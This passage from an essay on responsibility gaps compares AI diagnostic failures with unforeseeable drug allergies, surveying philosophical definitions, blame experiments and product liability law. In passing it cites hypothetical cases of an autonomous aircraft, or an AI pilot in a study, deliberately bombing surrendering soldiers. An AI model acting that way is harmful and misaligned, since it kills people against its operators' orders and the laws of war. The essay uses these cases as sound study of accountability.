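The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because London also wants trials that measure what happens to patients. In 2023 Hatherley and colleagues pointed to a lack of evidence that even very accurate systems improved patients' health. The Swedish breast screening trial has since shown that radiologists working with AI find more cancers, a result that holds whether or not anyone can explain the AI's scores. London's argument is stronger where a trial like this exists, but without one a doctor can reasonably prefer a program she can understand.

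London's comparison with lithium has another weakness, because an AI system, unlike a drug, can recommend a different treatment from the one a specialist favours. Hatherley points out that she cannot then ask the system to defend its reasoning as she would ask a colleague. She could defer to whichever of the two is more reliable, but often no one knows which that is, and the one that is more reliable across the whole population may be less reliable for patients with her patient's disease. Opacity is therefore a bigger problem in a source of advice than in a treatment.

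Software that explains an opaque system's answers afterwards may help. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, admit that such explanations only approximate what the system did. But they cite a study in which radiologists used an AI system to look for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system highlighted the parts of the image that had most influenced it. They were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Other experiments have been less encouraging, and in some, explanations made people trust the system too much. So a hospital that doesn't use such explanations is not obviously negligent.

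Opacity matters most for blame when it hides a fault that careful people would otherwise have found. Hatherley and Sparrow mention a system that learned to class pneumonia patients with asthma as at low risk of death. Fewer of these patients died in the data because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. Any doctor who could read the system's rule would have seen the danger.

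Suppose a hospital had used an unreadable version of this system and sent home an asthmatic patient, who then died. The designers might say that nobody knew about the rule. That would be a poor excuse if a readable model would have predicted deaths just as well, because the designers would have chosen not to know. It would be a much better excuse if no readable model predicted them nearly as well and the designers had tested the system thoroughly in other ways.

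### The closest and weakest comparisons

In Quartz's *Who's to blame when a machine botches your surgery?*, the law professor Michael Froomkin describes an algorithm that diagnoses a bacterial infection, checks the patient's records and prescribes a routine antibiotic, to which the patient has an unknown allergy. Any reasonable doctor would have done the same, and the bad result does not prove that anyone made a mistake. Although the harm in this case is itself an allergic reaction to a drug, the algorithm did not really fail, so the case does not help much with systems that do.

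Among real failures, the comparison works best for those of a locked program with a narrow task, tested on the kind of patients it serves, such as one that calculates doses of a blood thinner. The patient who bears the risk also gets the benefit, and if the dose is too high, bleeding may reveal the mistake fairly soon. If such a program gave one patient too much because of a rare condition that no one knew was relevant, the failure would be hard to distinguish from an unforeseeable allergy in any way that matters for blame.

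Programs that read scans differ more from a drug allergy, since a missed tumour may stay hidden for a year while the same fault affects patients elsewhere. A system that keeps learning in use differs even more, because a good trial result may no longer describe it.

The comparison is weakest for driverless cars. A whole fleet may run the same software, the company can change it at any time, and the people it injures may never have agreed to the risk or gained anything from it. A car might still hit a cyclist because of a strange reflection that no one could have anticipated, and perhaps no one would be to blame. To establish that, investigators would need to know how often the cars hit cyclists compared with human drivers, what the last update changed, and whether the same thing had happened to another car in the fleet. When a patient reacts to penicillin for the first time, investigators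 can often clear the doctor using the notes of one appointment.

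## Whether harm without a wrongdoer is a responsibility gap

In one imagined case, a man in Tennessee receives his first dose of the new cancer drug cetuximab in 2004 and dies of anaphylaxis, because tick bites that no one has yet connected with the drug have made him allergic to it. In another, years later, a program misses a plum-sized tumour in a man's chest because of a rare surgical clip that no one had any reason to suspect, and he dies. Investigators find that everyone involved in both cases took proper care.

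Sparrow and Hatherley would say that neither death leaves a responsibility gap. Some philosophers disagree, partly because they mean different things by the term. The term can mean that no one is responsible for a harm, that no one is responsible even though someone seems to deserve blame, or that no one is responsible even though some moral practice requires someone to be.

### Rival definitions

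The first definition is too broad to be useful. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a careful scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and breaks a glass tube of poison, killing her colleagues. She caused their deaths, but neither she nor anyone else is morally responsible for them. If a death for which nobody is morally responsible is enough for a responsibility gap, then both men's deaths leave one, but so does every death by lightning.

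In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) uses a narrower definition, on which there is a gap if nobody can justly be blamed for what an autonomous system did, and if this is because of the system's autonomy. The death from cetuximab does not meet this definition, since a drug is not an autonomous system. It is harder to tell whether the missed tumour does.

Königs points out that a machine's autonomy does not excuse everyone. An engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to find out what might go wrong is to blame if it injures bystanders, even though she could not have predicted what it would do. So a gap can arise only where people took care and meant no harm. But such people are usually also blameless when ordinary machines go wrong. Königs therefore asks what conduct would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous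 one, and he thinks no one has given a clear answer.

The death may leave a responsibility gap. A programmer who released ordinary medical software without reading through the code would be careless, but a designer who releases a neural network unread is not, because nobody can read through a network the way they read code. If reading ordinary code would have revealed the problem with the clip, the way the network works is part of the reason no one is to blame, and the death leaves a gap in Königs's sense.

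This does little to show that AI raises a special moral problem, though. The programmer and the designer have the same duty to look for mistakes in whatever ways are likely to find them. The makers of cetuximab couldn't discover who would react to it by reading its formula, either. The only reason their case doesn't count as a gap is that Königs reserves the word for machines.

Other writers say a responsibility gap also requires that people want someone to blame. The philosopher John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish somebody for what a machine did, but no one deserves punishment. Königs treats this desire as an optional part of the definition. If it were the deciding part, whether a death left a gap would depend on how the people affected felt, such as whether the widow was furious or resigned.

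Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that leading theories can assign and the amount that robust intuitions call for. A desire to blame someone is not enough to create one. A woman who loses her house in a storm may look for someone to blame, but if everyone took reasonable precautions, all sides agree that she can't reasonably expect to find anyone, so Da Silva sees no gap.

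The death from cetuximab is much like the storm. The missed tumour seems different at first because any radiologist would have seen it, so it feels as if someone must be to blame. That feeling probably comes from assuming that someone was careless, and most people who believed the investigators would probably stop feeling that way.

Da Silva also discusses a definition by Johannes Himmelreich that separates the two deaths more sharply. For Himmelreich, there is a gap if a merely minimal agent does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A drug is not even a minimal agent, so cetuximab leaves no gap. But most people would hold a radiologist responsible for missing a tumour the size of a plum, so the program seems to leave one.

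It is doubtful whether a program that only classifies scans is an agent at all. Königs also objects that whether a human would be responsible for the same mistake depends on which human one imagines. A radiologist who missed the tumour because she was looking at her phone would be responsible, but one who missed it because she was having a stroke would not. People naturally imagine the careless radiologist because carelessness is the obvious explanation when a human makes such a mistake, but it does not explain the program's mistake.

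Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer build a moral claim into the definition of a responsibility gap. As Königs reads them, a gap exists only when it is appropriate, and not just tempting, to hold someone to account, but there is no suitable person. This comes close to a contradiction, since it is hard to see how blaming somebody could be appropriate if blaming each particular person would be wrong. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call the concept incoherent.

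The definition makes more sense for a practice that cannot properly continue unless someone is responsible. Sparrow thinks just war is such a practice. Medicine doesn't seem to be one, since nobody thinks doctors must stop prescribing antibiotics because some allergic reactions are no one's fault. Anyone who uses this definition to find a gap in the second man's death would have to explain why medicine requires someone to be responsible for a missed tumour but not for a drug reaction.

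Some philosophers would divide up the concept of a responsibility gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and proposes two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish a gap in blame from two gaps in explanation and a fourth gap, in which designers and users are not aware enough of their duties. Separating blame from explanation is useful because the second man's family may lack an explanation as well as a culprit if no one can work out why the clip caused the program's error. But the first man's family would also have had no explanation until researchers traced the allergy to ticks.

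### Whether such gaps do any harm

Simpson and Müller think that a gap can exist and be acceptable. They call this kind of gap the "permissible malfunction blameworthiness gap". In their example, a company sells a malaria drug that it knows can cause hallucinations, and Andy has them. The company is responsible for his hallucinations because it sold the drug knowing this, but it is not to blame if the drug is within its tolerance level.

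They also borrow the philosopher Judith Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it. Someone who turns a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one infringes that worker's right not to be killed, but does not violate it if turning the trolley was permissible. Using a robot that attacks one civilian for every 100 soldiers might likewise be permissible, even though it infringes the civilians' rights.

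Sparrow and Hatherley could accept most of what Simpson and Müller say about the drug without calling the result a responsibility gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny that there are gaps. They argue that a harm may be blameless, and that if it isn't, people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. For them, the key question is whether the machine's level of risk was morally acceptable.

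The point about rights is substantive. A patient who agrees to take a drug for her own good and reacts badly has not obviously had a right infringed, but a cyclist hit by a driverless car probably has, even if nobody did wrong.

Königs considers two reasons to worry about responsibility gaps. The first is that people will take less care if no one may justly blame them, punish them or make them pay. He replies that a gap arises only when people did take care. Careless designers can still justly be blamed, punished or made to pay, so they have as much to fear as before.

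This is right in principle, but in practice other people may not be able to tell who was careful. The company that built a program often holds most of the evidence and can easily claim that no one could have foreseen the failure. Careless companies might escape blame quite often. That would be a serious problem, but it is a problem of finding the culprit, as with the chewing gum, and drug companies can try the same excuse.

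The second reason is respect. Sparrow objected that autonomous weapons treat enemies like vermin. Königs answers that there are other ways to show respect. A government could put up monuments to the people its weapons killed, or commanders could observe a minute's silence. If they had to choose between showing respect and saving a life, they should save the life.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes a similar point about AI in general. Mourners at a funeral affirm that the dead person mattered without having to blame anyone. Punishment is not always necessary to prevent another accident either, since a programmer may do so by correcting the system.

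The argument about prevention is good if somebody actually corrects the system. The argument about respect is less convincing in war, because a minute's silence from a commander who will use the same weapon tomorrow might not mean much to the relatives. It is more convincing in medicine, because the hospital was trying to help the man whose tumour it missed and can hardly be accused of treating him like vermin.

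Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), objects that Königs can't both accept that responsibility gaps exist and deny that they are a problem. He thinks this is like saying that a calamity happened but bothered no one. He was indifferent to the news that the solar system has eight planets instead of nine, but he could not be indifferent to news of another sociopath in his neighbourhood. Anyone who understands the word "sociopath" knows that this is bad news, and Champagne thinks the same is true of "responsibility gap".

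Königs had already answered this in a note, saying that if the definition makes every gap a problem, then his claim is that there are no gaps. So Champagne may be right about the meaning of "gap", but this does not show that anything is wrong in the cases Königs has in mind.

Champagne also argues that those are the wrong cases, because a real gap requires a robot with something like free will. When such a robot does harm, it has not malfunctioned, because its makers built it to decide for itself. He criticises Huzeyfe Demirtas for comparing an AI that unexpectedly malfunctions to an arrow that kills someone even though the soldier who shot it took all reasonable precautions. He prefers a comparison to the cartoon revolver in *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, which is loaded with little cowboys, and asks whether anyone would give the police a gun whose bullets might choose their own direction.

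The cartoon revolver is a good comparison for Sparrow's aircraft, which bombed the prisoners for its own reasons, but a poor one for a program that misses a tumour, because missing a tumour is clearly a malfunction. Champagne himself begins by saying that nobody has yet built robots that can make their own decisions.

He also understates how much the makers of such a robot would matter. He writes that if it spontaneously murdered people, it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built it. But he accepts that training inclines a machine towards some kinds of behaviour, so a careful maker could at least make murders much less likely.

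### The driver with epilepsy

Perhaps there is usually someone to blame, namely the person who knowingly took the risk, as Lauwaert and Oimann argue in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*. In their example, a driver with epilepsy is responsible for injuring a cyclist because he knew he might have a seizure at the wheel.

Lauwaert and Oimann apply the same reasoning to a person who travels in a driverless car. He doesn't know when or where it will have an accident, but he knows, or ought to know, that it might hit a cyclist. If he weighs this danger against the chance to work during the journey and uses the car anyway, they think he is a proper candidate for punishment when it hits one.

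A doctor who prescribes penicillin meets the same conditions, because she knows that it occasionally causes anaphylaxis and weighs this risk against the infection. So if a patient has anaphylaxis, the argument implies that the doctor is a proper candidate for punishment.

Suppose that 1,000 doctors each prescribe 500 courses of penicillin tablets a year for 40 years. If one course in 255,000 causes anaphylaxis, about 75 of these doctors would have at least one patient who suffers it. It would be very odd to punish those 75 when the other 925 had prescribed in the same way.

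Lauwaert and Oimann could reply, as they say about the driver, that a candidate for punishment need not be punished. But they also say there are good reasons to punish a responsible person rather than someone else, and there is no good reason to punish any of these doctors.

The driver is different because he probably should not have been driving. People would criticise him even if he had got home safely, whereas nobody criticises the 925 doctors. If he had not had a seizure for ten years and his neurologist had told him he was no more dangerous than other drivers, it would be hard to blame him for the crash. Every driver knows that cars sometimes hit cyclists, so knowing about a risk can't be enough to make someone blameworthy. The risk must also be one they should not have taken.

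The argument therefore applies to people who use AI systems recklessly, but not to those who had good reason to use them. Lauwaert and Oimann also concede that there may be a gap when no one could have foreseen the consequences, so their view fits the medical cases rather badly. A physician would be responsible for missed tumours that fall within the program's known miss rate, which are much like ordinary side effects, but perhaps no one would be responsible for the tumour it missed because of the clip. If there is a gap in that case, there is also one for the first man's reaction to cetuximab, which was no easier to foresee.

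### Delegating a decision

Porter tries to cover unforeseen harms as well. She argues that when people delegate a decision to a machine, the consequences are attributable to them as if they had acted themselves. Delegating involves more than starting something, because people who delegate also authorise the machine to act in their place. By contrast, someone who organises a cricket match isn't responsible if the ball knocks out a fielder. The consequences of delegating are attributable to people even when they no longer control the details, because delegating means giving up that control.

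One of Porter's examples is Jacinta, whose self-driving car is taking her to the supermarket when a small child runs into the road. Tree shadows confuse the car's sensors, and it hits the child. Jacinta decided to let the car drive, but its engineers had prepared it for that job and regulators had approved it. Porter traces responsibility to all of them.

Porter's theory treats an AI system and a drug differently. A hospital that uses the program hands over a judgement that a radiologist would otherwise make, but an oncologist who gives a patient cetuximab hands no judgement to the drug. So she can trace the missed tumour to the people who decided to use the program, but her reasoning does not extend to the allergic reaction.

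However, she means only that others may fairly assess what these people did. To escape blame, they must have avoided negligence, considered whether the risk was fair to those who would bear it, and had a purpose that justified it. A hospital that adopted a well-tested program to find more tumours could meet all these conditions. No one there would then be to blame for the missed tumour, just as the oncologist is not to blame for the reaction. A hospital that only wanted to save money might be to blame, even for a failure that nobody could have foreseen.

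This is a strict standard. Porter does not count a morally neutral purpose, such as a trip to the supermarket, as a good moral reason to expose pedestrians to the risk of being hit by a machine. But if the car drives better than Jacinta does, she would have put them in more danger by driving it herself. Few people think that drivers are to blame for any accident on the way to the supermarket, however careful they were.

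### Too many responsible people

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), thinks that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. By "responsible" he means answerable, as Duff's neighbour is for the damage to a parked car. On his view, someone is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did everything the duty required.

Kiener's main example, from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener thinks it would be disrespectful for the driver to dismiss the accident as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. He argues that the best explanation of this is that the driver is answerable for the child's death. He admits that most philosophers do not recognise this kind of responsibility. David Shoemaker, for instance, thinks people are answerable only for things that reflect their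 judgement, and the driver's judgement was not at fault.

With AI, many people may be in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs a vehicle's software to speed up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Kiener says Carol and Dan are both answerable, and in a more realistic case so are the testers, regulators and others who contributed. Someone who contributed only a little is still answerable, though it may make sense to question the main contributors first.

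The same reasoning applies to cetuximab. The oncologist, the manufacturer and the regulator all contributed to the first man's death, and they all had a duty to guard against harm from the drug. So if many people are answerable when an AI system fails, many are also answerable when a patient has an unforeseeable allergic reaction.

Kiener's view is therefore compatible with Sparrow and Hatherley's, because all these people may be answerable without being to blame. It is also compatible with a gap in blame. A family could ask many people to explain what happened, but Kiener does not identify anyone who is at fault.

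### Whether people want someone to blame

Several researchers have tested how people assign blame for harm done by AI. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, based their experiment on Sparrow's aircraft example. They recruited 398 people and kept 307 (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany) after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or were not native speakers.

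Participants read about a General Smith, who sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory. The pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. For some participants, chosen at random, the pilot was an experienced human called Woods. For the others, it was EMEX2, an AI system that could make its own decisions. All participants rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

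The participants were quite willing to hold the AI system morally responsible, although Sparrow had expected people to balk at this. They also partly excused the human involved. This supports the worry in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) that AI systems may become "responsibility shields" by absorbing blame that belongs to people.

Kneer and Christen conclude that responsibility gaps conflict with a strong human inclination towards retribution. But they asked participants about responsibility, not about wanting to punish anyone. In addition, the AI pilot in their study deliberately committed a war crime, so the results may not apply to a program that misses a tumour by mistake.

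In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors and each judge two of four stories about unintentional harm. The researchers first taught them what legal fault means, including lack of care and foreseeability. In one story, scammers fake a kidnapping with a voice cloned from a woman's TikTok videos, and they succeed because her husband does not check their claim. The others involve a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data.

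The jurors then divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. About 36% gave some of the fault to the system. The researchers explained that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. Much of the system's share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases in which a juror had blamed the system, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

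Danaher has warned that people who want someone to blame but cannot find anyone suitable may choose a scapegoat. The experiment suggests that this could happen, and that the scapegoat might even be the victim. But the researchers wrote each story with a particular division of fault in mind, so they were not testing what people think when nobody is at fault. Asking jurors to divide fault into percentages also makes it hard for them to answer that some of it belongs to no one.

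Other experiments have had mixed results on whether people blame machines more than humans. In one cited by Nguyen and colleagues, people blamed an automated driver less than a human driver when the two shared control of a car and both made mistakes. In another, people blamed automated drivers more than human ones.

What these findings show about responsibility gaps depends partly on what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), distinguish two views. On the first, people are responsible because they meet conditions such as control and knowledge, and other people's anger is at best a sign that they meet them. On the second, which comes from P. F. Strawson's 1962 paper "Freedom and Resentment", whether someone is responsible depends on the practice of holding people responsible.

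Surveys matter more on Strawson's view, but even there they can't settle the question. If most people started to blame young children as they blame adults, the children would not become responsible. Followers of Strawson usually say the reaction must also be fitting.

Experiments can show that people want someone to blame, which is part of what Danaher means by a retribution gap, but they can't show that anyone deserves blame. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) mentions two replies to Danaher. One is that people may be able to control their desire for retribution. The other is that a conflict between this desire and the law is dangerous only if it destabilises legal or moral institutions.

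In a better test of the drug comparison, researchers would tell one group about an unforeseeable drug allergy and another about an equally unforeseeable AI failure. They would make it clear to both groups that everyone had taken proper care, then ask who was to blame and allow "nobody" as an answer. If the two groups gave similar answers, ordinary opinion would support Sparrow and Hatherley. If people blamed someone only for the AI failure, the researchers could ask them why. Participants might have noticed a difference that philosophers have missed, or they might doubt that the company had been careful.

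## What the injured person is owed when nobody did wrong

Suppose investigators have cleared everyone involved with the program that missed a plum-sized tumour because of a surgical clip. The patient's widow may still want an apology and an explanation of why the program failed. She may want the company to make sure no one else dies the same way. She may also need money, because the family has lost his wages.

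The widow can ask for an explanation, an apology, a correction to the program and compensation without claiming that anyone is to blame. As Duff argued, people owe an explanation for harm they caused even when the explanation will clear them. An apology is harder, because "I'm sorry" can express sadness about the death or admit fault. If the physician did nothing wrong, admitting fault would be false, and the widow might go on believing that carelessness killed her husband. The company should correct the program whether or not anyone was at fault. Compensation also requires deciding who should pay, and the people best able to pay may have had little to do with the death.

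### The lorry driver

Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will probably feel terrible, and Williams called this feeling agent-regret. Anyone, even a passenger in the cab, can regret that the accident happened, but only the driver can regret it as something he did. He may also want to do something for the child's family. His friends will rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault, but they would think less of him if he agreed at once. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze 2022) quotes Williams's remark that there is "something special about his relation to this happening", which the driver's innocence does not remove.

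Agent-regret differs from guilt because a person can feel it while knowing she did nothing wrong. A doctor whose patient died after a first dose of cetuximab in 2004 might go to the funeral and think about him for years without believing she had been negligent. Goetze suggests that the driver is troubled partly by uncertainty about what he might have done differently, even though he had no reason at the time to act differently. The doctor might similarly wonder whether she could have given the drug more slowly.

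But even if a decent person would feel this way, it doesn't follow that she owes the family anything.

### Goetze's argument

Goetze accepts that often no one is to blame for what an autonomous system does, but argues that its developers must still "take responsibility", which means taking on some of the duties that a guilty person would have had.

The argument begins with a family dinner at which a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. Although the parents didn't pour it, people expect them to apologise, check that the cousin isn't hurt and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves. People have similar expectations of someone whose dog bites a passer-by.

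Goetze explains these cases by what he calls moral entanglement. A person is morally entangled with the behaviour of someone or something else when it is unclear where her own agency ends and the other's begins. The parents helped make the child what he is, so no one can fully separate what they did from what he did. Entanglement is stronger when the connection is more central to who the person is. Strong entanglement obliges her to take responsibility, while weak entanglement only gives her some reason to. This is why a parent who shrugs off a child's behaviour seems worse than a citizen who shrugs off the government's.

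Goetze thinks developers are entangled with their systems in two ways. They choose the training data and the rewards and judge when training is finished, so even what a system learns for itself partly reflects their aims. Their professional role also puts them in the best position to anticipate and correct harm. When a system does harm, as in Goetze's main example of a drone that kills a child, developers may therefore owe the victims an apology, an explanation or compensation. They should also adjust the system and review how they build such systems, or perhaps give up that kind of work.

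The argument also lets developers take some of the credit when things go well, much as parents can be proud of their children. The designer of a program that finds hundreds of tumours a year will probably welcome that credit, but it would be odd for her to accept it and treat the tumours the program misses as nothing to do with her.

### Whether the blameless can have such duties

One objection is that it is unfair to require a blameless person to take responsibility, because having to apologise and pay looks a lot like punishment. Goetze raises a version of this worry about others' proposals to assign responsibility to computing professionals through professional codes. It might seem unfair to make them bear it merely because they are well placed to do something. Goetze thinks that entanglement gives them a reason to bear it.

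The objection is too sweeping, since blameless people often have duties to those they have harmed. A driver who hits a cyclist through no fault of his own must stop and help, and no one regards this as a punishment. But how much we can ask of him depends on how great the burden would be. We can ask him to call an ambulance and tell the police what happened, but few people would say he must sell his house to pay for the cyclist's treatment.

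Developers' jobs also include explaining the failure and correcting the program, so it is hardly unfair to require this of them. It would be unfair to make an engineer use their own savings to compensate the widow. If anyone should pay, the company should, since it sold the program and can insure itself. So the objection is strongest against personal compensation and apologies that admit fault, and weak against the other demands.

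Another problem is that Goetze makes the strength of the obligation depend on the person's identity. If two engineers did equal work on the program, but one thinks of herself as an engineer above all else and the other only wants the salary, it would be strange for the first to owe the widow more. Goetze could reply that the obligation depends on the professional role, not on how much someone cares about it. That is a better view, but it relies less on entanglement than on the ordinary idea that a job comes with duties, including some about what to do after an accident.

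### The prescriber and the developer

A doctor who prescribes a drug is in much the same position as the lorry driver. She gave the patient the tablet herself, and may have known him for years. The developer of a program may have been one of eighty people who worked on it, may have left the company before the man had his scan, and may never hear of his death. The doctor would probably feel more agent-regret than the developer.

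By Goetze's test, however, the developer has the closer connection, because her choices shaped how the program behaves, whereas the doctor did nothing to shape penicillin. A fairer comparison is with the people who developed the drug. Cetuximab's makers chose to grow it in mouse cells, which added the sugar that made patients in Tennessee so ill. They were entangled with those allergic reactions in roughly the way that the people who chose the training scans are entangled with the missed tumour. So if Goetze is right about AI, drug makers probably have similar duties. Goetze more or less accepts this, adding that similar gaps arguably arise when a car or a pet dog does harm.

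They can also help in different ways. The physician who relied on the program can sit down with the widow and tell her what happened. Only the developer can correct every copy of the program, but a letter from a stranger in another country might not comfort the widow much.

The number of injuries also matters. Most doctors will never have a patient who has anaphylaxis after taking penicillin tablets. If a program misses 20 tumours a year in each of 100 hospitals, its developers are connected with 2,000 missed tumours a year, too many for anyone to regret individually. So the company would need a routine for telling hospitals about mistakes, answering families' questions and dealing with claims.

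### Unforeseeable allergies in American law

Courts have been deciding for decades who should pay when a product causes an allergic reaction. Many US courts have relied on section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law published in 1965 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges and lawyers. The section's main rule, quoted in InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness*, makes businesses liable for physical harm from a product they sell in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user". This is strict liability, so it applies even if the seller took all possible care.

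Two of the institute's comments limit the rule in cases like the allergy. Under comment j, which deals with warnings, sellers may assume that people with common allergies know about them, so a farmer who sells eggs need not put a warning on the box (Lumen Learning uses a similar example). Sellers must warn about an ingredient if a substantial number of people are allergic to it, the danger isn't generally known, and they knew or should have known of the danger. In *Livingston v. Marie Callenders, Inc* (California Court of Appeal, 1999), a man had reacted badly to a restaurant's vegetable soup, which contained the flavour enhancer MSG. The trial court had dismissed his claim because there was nothing wrong with the soup. He argued that, under comment j, the restaurant could still be liable for not warning him.

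According to a passage quoted in *Mountain v. Procter and Gamble Company* (1970), a company does not have to change a formula that is safe for the overwhelming majority of its customers, but it may have to warn the few it knows the product will seriously injure.

Comment k is about products that no one can make completely safe. Its main example, as reprinted in LSU Law's *Comment k* (2002), is the rabies vaccine, which quite often had terrible side effects when the institute wrote the comment. Since rabies leads to "a dreadful death", selling and using the vaccine was fully justified. Under comment k, if the seller prepares such a product properly and gives a proper warning, the product is not defective and the seller is not strictly liable for the harm it does.

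Together, these comments probably leave the family of the man who died from cetuximab in 2004 with no claim against the company. It couldn't have warned doctors about an allergy that nobody had discovered, and the drug was useful enough to justify its known risks. Sparrow and Hatherley would say something similar about blame, but here the conclusion also determines whether the family is compensated.

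But American courts have not always followed this line. In *Green v. Smith & Nephew* (2000 WI App 192), the Wisconsin Court of Appeals upheld a jury's strict-liability verdict for a woman injured by the company's latex gloves, including $584,000 for pain, suffering and disability. An NYU Law course outline summarises the case as liability for an unforeseeable allergic reaction. In 2011, Wisconsin's legislature changed the law to require a foreseeable risk in claims about a product's design.

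The jury in Green's case also heard that the company that later bought the glove business had reduced the amount of protein in the gloves. So the gloves, unlike the rabies vaccine, were fairly easy to improve. Software is usually more like the gloves. The maker of a diagnostic program could say that nobody knows how to build one that never misses a tumour, but would find it harder to say that its own program could not have been better.

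### Europe's defence and Germany's exception

The European Union has had strict liability for defective products since 1985. Under an exception called the development-risk defence, a producer does not have to pay if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (Izquierdo Grau, Hofmann and Pflücke, 2025) describes the defence as one of the pillars of product liability law. The makers of cetuximab could have used it in 2004 if a court had found the drug defective.

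The defence protects companies from paying for harm caused by risks they couldn't have known about. If the company doesn't pay, the patient's family bears the loss, even though they knew less about the risk than the company did.

In Germany, by contrast, the Medicines Act of 1976, passed after the thalidomide disaster, makes a drug company compensate people harmed by a drug they used as intended, if the harm is greater than medical science considers acceptable. The company must pay even if no one could have discovered the danger when the drug went on sale. A 2002 reform set the maximum at €600,000 per person, or a pension of €36,000 a year.

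The German rule works rather like a tolerance level. It helps patients when a drug is unexpectedly harmful, but not when they have a rare reaction to a good drug. Doctors accept that penicillin occasionally causes anaphylaxis, so a German family would probably get nothing if a relative died of it. They would have a better case if a drug caused severe reactions as often as cetuximab did in Tennessee.

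### Funds that pay without fault

The unlucky patient can do better with a fund that pays even if nobody sold a bad product. The best-known example is America's National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 1986 when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. A tax on vaccines funds it, at 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The program presumes that a vaccine caused an injury if an official table lists the injury for that vaccine and it began within a set time, which for anaphylaxis has long been four hours. People with unlisted injuries have to show that the vaccine caused them.

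The 1986 law provides $250,000 for a death and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, along with medical costs and lost earnings. The limit for pain and suffering is less than half of what Green received for pain, suffering and disability. But she had to win a lawsuit, while a family whose child dies of anaphylaxis an hour after a vaccination doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. By 2024 the program had paid about $5 billion. It normally covers only injuries that are fatal or last more than six months, and most people recover from anaphylaxis much sooner.

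Since 1980, Japan has had a relief fund for people seriously harmed by medicines they used properly. Drug companies contribute to it. If a reaction kills a family's main earner, the family receives a pension for up to ten years, which was roughly 2.4 million yen a year for much of the 2010s. The fund excludes many cancer drugs because their serious side effects are so common that paying for all of them would be very expensive. It would probably not pay after a fatal reaction to the cancer drug cetuximab, though it would after one to penicillin.

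### The new European rules for software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products that go on sale after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December 2026", as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) still does. Products first sold on 9 December would have fallen under neither directive, since the old one covers only products sold before that day. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap. The directive works through national laws, some of which are late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that five days before the deadline Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

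The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product and treats its developers as manufacturers. A program is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. According to the preamble, a company can't escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects", and a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. The makers of Matthias's robot dog would therefore have difficulty escaping liability by arguing that it learned to gallop by itself.

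The claimant must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If the case is too complicated to prove, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The preamble gives two examples of links that may be too complicated to prove, one between a medicine and an illness, and the other requiring an explanation of how an AI system works inside.

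The development-risk defence is still available, and two of its features matter for AI. The test is objective, so it depends on the most advanced knowledge that anyone could have obtained, not on what the company knew. The relevant period can also last as long as the company controls the product, and being able to send out updates counts as control. A drug company loses control of a tablet when it sells it, but a software company may control a program for years. The article is slightly unclear because it refers to the state of knowledge when the product went on sale "or" while the manufacturer controlled it, whereas the preamble mentions only the period of control. On the preamble's reading, the company can't use the defence for harm that occurs after someone could have discovered the defect, if it could still have sent out an update.

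Member states may also keep existing laws that exclude the defence, or exclude it for particular kinds of product if this serves the public interest and is proportionate. A country could do this for medical AI. The directive does not affect special liability systems that existed in July 1985, such as Germany's rule for medicines.

### The withdrawn directive

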